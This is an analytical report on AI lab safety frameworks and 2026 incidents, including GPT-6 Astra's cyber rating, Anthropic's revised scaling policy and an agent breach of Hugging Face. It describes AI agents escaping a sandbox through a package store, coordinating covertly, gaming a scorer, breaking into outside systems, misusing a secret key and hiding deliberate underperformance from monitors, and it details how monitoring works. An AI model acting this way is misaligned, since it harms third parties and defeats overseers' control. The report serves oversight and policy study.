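3. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The committee can also halt a release under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California.

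The advisory group can give OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expert advice, but it cannot delay anything by itself because OpenAI lets him decide without it. Only the board and its committee can overrule him. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve for one year at a time.

OpenAI says that the advisory group made a recommendation on Astra and that the company's leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. Its account does not name the person who made that judgement or mention the board committee.

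### Four weeks from warning to release

OpenAI was already working more slowly when it recognised how capable Astra was. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it had stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters until it could secure them. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

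On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the model's files, and monitoring of every Astra agent.

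Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra tasks and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Other Astra training and testing continued because it met the new requirements.

Automated detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after a problem is first detected. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

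OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The release began two days later.

The evidence for a Critical rating came mainly from OpenAI's own tests. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and some standard tools, and let it work without advice. According to OpenAI, the model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and had a working exploit after 29 hours. The experts later found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official version. It also broke the security of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

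Other results were less clear. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, but OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of the flaws in training. In tests by the security firm Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's experts had demonstrated success against two. OpenAI could probably have argued that Astra was still at High, so it deserves some credit for choosing the stricter level.

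### Did OpenAI halt development?

Under its safety framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" of a model that reached Critical in cybersecurity until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". With Astra, it paused only the work that failed its new requirements and continued the rest. It restarted its largest training run, which was for future versions of the model, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical.

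In OpenAI's defence, the halt was only meant to last until the company had specified suitable standards. It started tightening its requirements as soon as it suspected that Astra might be Critical, and let work continue only where it met them. By the time OpenAI designated Astra Critical, it had stricter safeguards in place. The pauses were also disruptive, and some delayed research for weeks.

The weakness in this defence is that OpenAI wrote no Critical standard beforehand against which outsiders could compare Astra's safeguards. The 2025 framework has several pages of example safeguards for High and no equivalent for Critical. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it still described the update as a future step, and *Path to Astra* mentions no new version. OpenAI therefore worked out what Critical required while it had a nearly finished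 product to sell, and then judged for itself that it had done enough. The public system card summarises a longer internal report on the safeguards, part of which OpenAI withholds because attackers could use it.

I read the rule literally, as an instruction to stop until the standard exists. On that reading, OpenAI followed the rule's purpose more closely than its wording.

### What the restrictions did

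At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend that access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for verified defenders. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Defenders need these exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real, to decide which flaws to fix first. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

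The public version also has to resist jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol, and separate filters add further protection. Four outside firms tried to break the safeguards and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI found some in its own searches and says it has addressed them.

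Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security. The company plans to reduce these interruptions over time.

### Can OpenAI trust its own tests?

OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra stays within its limits better than Sol did. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI's release post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's rate as 48% and Astra's as zero.

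OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, against 73 of Sol's. In one of the 34, Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

Astra also showed signs of recognising that it was in a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that had three days with the model, found such signs in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

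Monitoring has also become harder. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In one experiment, OpenAI told the models to get questions about dangerous knowledge wrong on purpose and to hide it. A monitor reading only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to hide deliberate mistakes.

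That is a serious problem for any safety framework based on capability thresholds, because a model could stay below them by deliberately doing badly. OpenAI had told Astra to cheat in this experiment, and it is much less clear that the model would cheat unprompted. Monitors that also had access to the model's actions were much better at catching overt attacks, and in a related experiment they caught every successful attack on the forbidden target.

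### The UK institute's simulated attacks

AISI, the British government's testing body, examined Astra before its release and got a less reassuring result. It gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, to see whether Astra would go after targets outside the challenge. Other AI models simulated all the tools and their responses, so Astra could not reach any real system.

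OpenAI reports that Astra exceeded its permitted limits in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Clear instructions evidently greatly reduce this behavior, but people often give agents vague ones.

UK AISI published its own account on 28 September. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, pre-release Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates may not be directly comparable with the earlier 12%, since the test conditions may have differed.

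The comparison with Sol suggests the opposite of what OpenAI found in its test with the forbidden target. One possible reason is that OpenAI's test covered only two planted services, while AISI's gave the model a wider choice of targets. Astra is also a more capable hacker, so it may complete attacks that Sol would have started but not finished.

The simulation has important limits. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes spotted mistakes in them. If it attacked only when it had worked out that they were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before doing things they weren't allowed to do. Astra often asked the user for permission, yet in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Customers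 also use Astra with the filters on, and those filters might have stopped some of the attacks.

UK AISI had earlier seen similar behaviour outside a simulation, finding 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 test runs with live internet access. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible cause.

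OpenAI included AISI's early findings in the system card and released Astra anyway. AISI had no power to stop it.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

Unlike its predecessor, the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was held back. By 28 September, OpenAI had shelved the October release because the model strayed beyond its instructions. Under the Preparedness Framework, reliably following instructions is one of the safeguards OpenAI can count on against a misaligned model, so a model that fails at it may be unfit for release even if it crosses no new capability threshold. It is unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the delay or managers decided on it themselves.

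OpenAI kept expanding its product range in the meantime. On 29 September, it added a system card section on "dots", always-on agents that run on the original GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 50 days after the news that its predecessor would not be released. Such a delay costs much less when the developer can keep selling the previous model and has another nearly ready.

GPT-6.2 Astra was rated High for self-improvement, a level GPT-6 Astra had not reached in September. OpenAI defines High in this category as having the same effect as giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The only specific requirement at that level is stronger security. At Critical, where AI can fully automate AI research, OpenAI must again halt development until it has suitable safeguards. Halting would be harder than it was with Astra, because the model would be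 doing much of the company's research.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Two non-profits have published grades for the companies. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade developers in six areas, including safety frameworks. The panel works from public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. SaferAI scores how well each company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs its risks.

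| Developer | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

Google DeepMind objected to the July 2025 gradings, telling TIME that they left out some of its safety work. This is a fair complaint about any grading based largely on published documents, since a company can do good work without writing about it, though outsiders can hold a company only to what it has published.

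These grades all predate Astra and depend heavily on what the companies promise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made a more specific objection about the safeguards against misuse. It found the general approach fine but said it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI itself decided how much was enough for Astra, in the same announcement that declared the model Critical.

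## Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. It withdrew that promise in February 2026 and now promises to delay its most capable models only in certain situations, depending on what its competitors are doing. By that autumn its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking the whole industry to slow down together, and outside evaluators were working in Anthropic's offices.

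### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The promise was the core of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities but no real power to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. At each level, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights better before it continued training, and guard against misuse better before release.

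Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not meet those requirements in time. It would test for danger after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It also aimed for the tests to trigger a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which danger began. If danger began at 60 units, the warning would come at 10. A model that triggered no warning at 9 units would next be tested at 36, well below 60.

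Anthropic promised that if a test raised an alarm, the company would stop training until it had the safeguards ready or had shown that the test was too cautious. If a model had already passed the danger point, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the company's own policy.

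Anthropic loosened the details of its pledge before withdrawing it. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six (Anthropic, 2026). It also dropped the sixfold margin because it could not yet measure one reliably. But it kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

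### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do itself from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For models that can automate AI research, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong case that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not use the model, or stolen weights, to cause a catastrophe. For such models, Anthropic itself plans to finish ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work, and use AI to search the logs for problems.

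| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must pause or delay | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models | When it clearly leads with a "highly capable" model, or when all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are weaker |
| When it may resume | When the safeguards are in place | When the safeguards are in place, or when it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
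| Whether competitors' behaviour matters | Only in an extreme emergency | Yes |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same |

A "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. METR found this autumn that AI roughly doubles the pace of Anthropic's progress, which is close to that threshold, though METR may have used a different baseline. Even with a model above the threshold, Anthropic would have to delay as the leader only if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Claude Fable 5.2 came out, so Anthropic could hardly have claimed such a lead in November.

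Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of document. One, the **Frontier Safety Roadmap**, lists goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these public goals, not hard commitments, and says it will grade itself on them openly. It also says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it. By April it had met two modest goals by launching its security research projects, which is much easier than making them work, and completing an internal report on data retention.

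A **Risk Report**, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, including any that do large-scale research on their own. The company must say in the report whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, normally make the decision. But if they rely heavily on the argument that competitors would create the danger anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This gives the trust something close to a veto over reports that rely on it this way, at least until the board amends the policy. The trust cannot otherwise order a delay.

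Later revisions restored some of the old language without the obligation to pause. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require it. An April revision did more for outside scrutiny by letting the trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

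### The case for withdrawing it, and against

Anthropic argues that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. If it paused while less careful developers carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models and influence policy. It withdrew the pledge in anticipation of this situation, which it concedes had not yet arisen.

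In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views, defended the change. He wrote that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That description of the 2023 text is generous, because its emergency exception was for a rogue actor close to causing a catastrophe, not for ordinary competitors with weaker rules.

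The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. For instance, an engineer might have joined the company because of the pledge, or a legislator might have thought a law less urgent. If Anthropic can cancel a promise once keeping it becomes difficult, the promise protects people mainly before then.

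*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, sides with Anthropic on balance, arguing that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow in practice. That is a fair defence of the 2026 policy, but it relies on the critics' main point about the 2023 one, that Anthropic would not keep its pledge. The pledge did make backing out harder, because Anthropic had to publish and explain the change and was criticised for it, but this was not enough to stop the company.

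### Why pausing alone can lose

Anthropic's argument resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. In an example with invented numbers, two equally strong developers, A and B, must each decide whether to pause for a few months.

Each developer earns 10 points if both keep to the same schedule. A developer that pauses loses 1 point from delayed sales. If only one pauses, it also loses customers worth 5 points to the other. Each developer that continues creates a risk of accidents that reduces each developer's earnings by 3 points on average, since a serious accident at one would damage trust in both and lead to new restrictions on both.

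| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets 1, B gets 12 |
| **A continues** | A gets 12, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B pauses, A gets 12 by continuing and 9 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 4 by continuing and 1 by pausing. A does better by continuing in both cases, and the same is true of B. They therefore both continue and get 4 each, although they would have got 9 each if both had paused.

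More generally, a developer gains by continuing when

customers lost by pausing + cost of delay > its own accident losses avoided by pausing.

Here that is 5 + 1 > 3. A developer with a long lead loses few customers when it waits. If that lowered the 5 to 1, the left side would be 2, and pausing alone would be the better choice. Anthropic's 2026 commitment to delay when it is clearly ahead covers roughly this case, when a pause does the developer the least harm. Its restriction of Claude Mythos in April, when it believed it was ahead, fits this pattern.

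With verification, an agreement to pause can hold. If evaluators inside each company reported any cheating at once, and the other company then resumed, a company that cheated would get about 4 points instead of 12, which is worse than the 9 it gets by keeping the agreement. Even imperfect evaluators can be enough. If they catch cheating in time with probability *p*, a company that cheats can expect 4*p* + 12(1 − *p*) points, which is less than 9 when *p* is above 3/8.

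But verification doesn't help a developer that expects its competitor to continue openly. A binding rule would give that developer a reason to pause. If the law imposed a penalty of 4 points for continuing, A would get 8 instead of 12 for continuing if B paused, and 0 instead of 4 if B continued. Pausing would then be the better choice in both cases. The regulator would still need inspectors to find out who was breaking the rule.

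*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) had proposed an arrangement of this kind. If one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, the other participants would be told and would pause related work too. One difficulty is that competitors who agree to hold back products may break competition law.

The example includes only two frontier developers, but there are more, and some are in China. It also counts only the companies' own gains and losses, not the effects on the public. A pause would lower the public's risk of a catastrophe and delay the benefits of better AI.

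### The call to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, employees published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that the industry must improve its models' capabilities more slowly because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

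He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

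Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. In the payoff example, this corresponds to offering verification before there was an agreement to verify. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. The release was consistent with the essay, but it shows how little the essay immediately required of Anthropic.

Sam Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*), and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but he thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding capabilities from the public would not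 have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal test.

President Trump refused. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Without either government's support, the second and third steps had little chance of becoming binding rules.

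### Evaluators inside Anthropic

By 15 October, six evaluators from METR had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

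These terms followed a dispute over publication. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes people who said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports. The conflict is hard to avoid because a detail that would help a competitor may also be one an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

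Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, so Faculty's parent has a large stake in the relationship. METR takes no money from AI companies, which makes it the more credible critic, though Anthropic still chose it.

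Tom's Hardware reported in October that OpenAI had not presented its own plan. In December, thezvi credited "the labs" with letting evaluators in, so OpenAI may have started doing so. But he found in the same post, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the companies were not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised. Even full access would not yet enforce a slowdown, because the companies have not agreed on a speed limit for evaluators to check.

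### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training in August and September 2026, although they had no agreement with each other and no law required them to. OpenAI's August pauses were partial. They included a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning and set some research back by weeks, but the company still released GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest training run.

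OpenAI paused training again in September. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, but it could have trained most of the model before the pause, so the release does not show whether the pause has ended. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November despite its pauses.

The payoff table implies that neither company should have paused, but it describes a pause of several months. A two-week pause in part of a company's training loses far fewer customers. The breach at Hugging Face also gave each company reason to expect larger losses from another accident of its own. If a developer's own accident losses rose from 3 points to 7 in the example, it would do better to pause even if its competitor continued. The companies' behaviour therefore fits the theory reasonably well, and it gives little reason to expect either of them to stop alone for half a year.

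### From a pledge to a law

In June, Amodei called for a government agency that could block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In November, he outlined a fuller law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Such a law would address Anthropic's stated reason for withdrawing the pledge, because competitors would have to slow down too.

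Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. If Anthropic stopped believing that companies can build it safely, he writes, "we would stop". Thezvi replies that Amodei does not explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would find out in time if he were wrong.

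The worry about authoritarian states applies mainly to a pause that leaves them out. Thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause by every relevant developer, including Chinese ones.

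## The Hugging Face breach and who answered for it

From 11 to 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and OpenAI took another week to find that its agents were responsible. In June, another OpenAI agent had opened non-public files in an Australian government health portal, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. American regulators and senators have since demanded explanations, but holding a company liable is hard when no person ordered the break-in.

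### From the first warnings to the attack

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, traces the breach to a test called ExploitGym. Each agent in the test gets software with a security flaw and must exploit it to capture a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, sealed computer environments with no direct internet connection. The agents could still install ordinary software from an internal package store, and many of them shared one login for it.

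They got out through that store. On 8 May an agent in training had tried to use it to fetch online files it needed for a spreadsheet task. By 13 May, agents were leaving one another notes there.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store during training | An internal team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access at about this time |
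| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Took the store offline, blocked the known flaws and warned the store's maker |
| 7–9 July | Found another flaw and reached the internet again | Had resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
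| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Began investigating after an alert |

Most of the agents' activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. The agents gathered login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, then used them in combination with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 of its production workers (the processes that handle datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from access to one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

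### What the agents were after

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board inside the package store, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), also published on 26 August.

The trouble started with tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

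Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and within hours had worked out how to calculate the flags without hacking anything. But they believed the automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. So they attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the transcript check, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and passed.

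OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying to find the solutions online. METR thinks learning about the scorer mattered more to them than stealing answers. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, and an answer key would not have helped them. But METR had to use AI tools, which it says are often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it may have missed other motives.

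The agents' written reasoning also shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in anyway, partly to help the others. One agent refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage that a reader highlighted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

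### How the guardrails failed

The sandbox relied too heavily on one shared service, the package store. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet, but the store could still fetch things from outside for them. Blocking the known flaws in early July did not solve this, because the agents kept their access to the store and found another flaw within two days of the restart.

Monitoring worked in June, when an alert on the 27th led staff to the right test and to the message board. It failed in July, and the alert that started the investigation came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. That alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI.

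OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June, but the on-call team decided they did not have to. When the store failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. This was probably the easiest failure to prevent, because OpenAI only needed to tell them what its own responders had found. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response.

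Training had also made the behaviour more likely. In one task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program. It found a way into where OpenAI stored the original, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

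OpenAI says its commercial products have protections that the test lacked. One is a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. In early experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had good reason to switch off filters that would have stopped the hacking it wanted to measure, but a reviewer that blocked only attacks on systems outside the sandbox might not have affected the measurement.

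### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken in and that the company had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible. It had used GLM-5.2 for its investigation because the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests. Their filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

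The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the breach. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail, and it shows how little OpenAI knew about what its own agents had done.

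OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model, though it found and shut down another version from the same family four days later.

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, excluding the incidents in May, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. METR also had no mandate to judge OpenAI's conduct. CrowdStrike, a security firm working for OpenAI, validated key findings.

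OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the engagement. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. It also admits that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions. A LessWrong commenter wanted the law to require access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for deeper investigations into the causes of such incidents, which could take weeks or months.

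### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia without the safeguards usually applied to public models. It failed to get non-public data from one government health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on almost 100 pages of documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

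OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. The company told the government on 10 September by emailing an address the public uses to report security problems. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email almost 36 hours later. It confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

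Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman in California earlier in September, but the government got no formal notice until about a week later, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government was not eager for publicity either; the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to reveal the breach without mutual agreement.

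Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the matter with Altman and called the breach unacceptable in a speech at the United Nations on 24 September, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* reports. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the company's apology before a parliamentary inquiry. He said OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet improperly, and that it would support mandatory incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

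### Other incidents and their delays

Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, reached real systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that two Claude models and an internal Anthropic model broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

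| Developer | Incident | When it happened | When the developer disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents used exposed credentials to create a Hugging Face repository | 26 May | 26 August at the latest | Up to 92 days |
| OpenAI | An agent opened non-public Medicare files | 18 June | 10 September, to the government | 84 days |
| OpenAI | Agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July | 8 days after it ended |
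| OpenAI | An agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | At most 5 days |
| Anthropic | Models breached three organisations | From April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about 55 days to discover and document the breach, then 29 more to tell the government. A law requiring a report within three days of discovery would have removed nearly all of the 29-day delay but none of the first 55 days. It might even give careless developers an advantage, since a company that never reviews its old test runs discovers nothing to report. A reporting deadline therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor agents.

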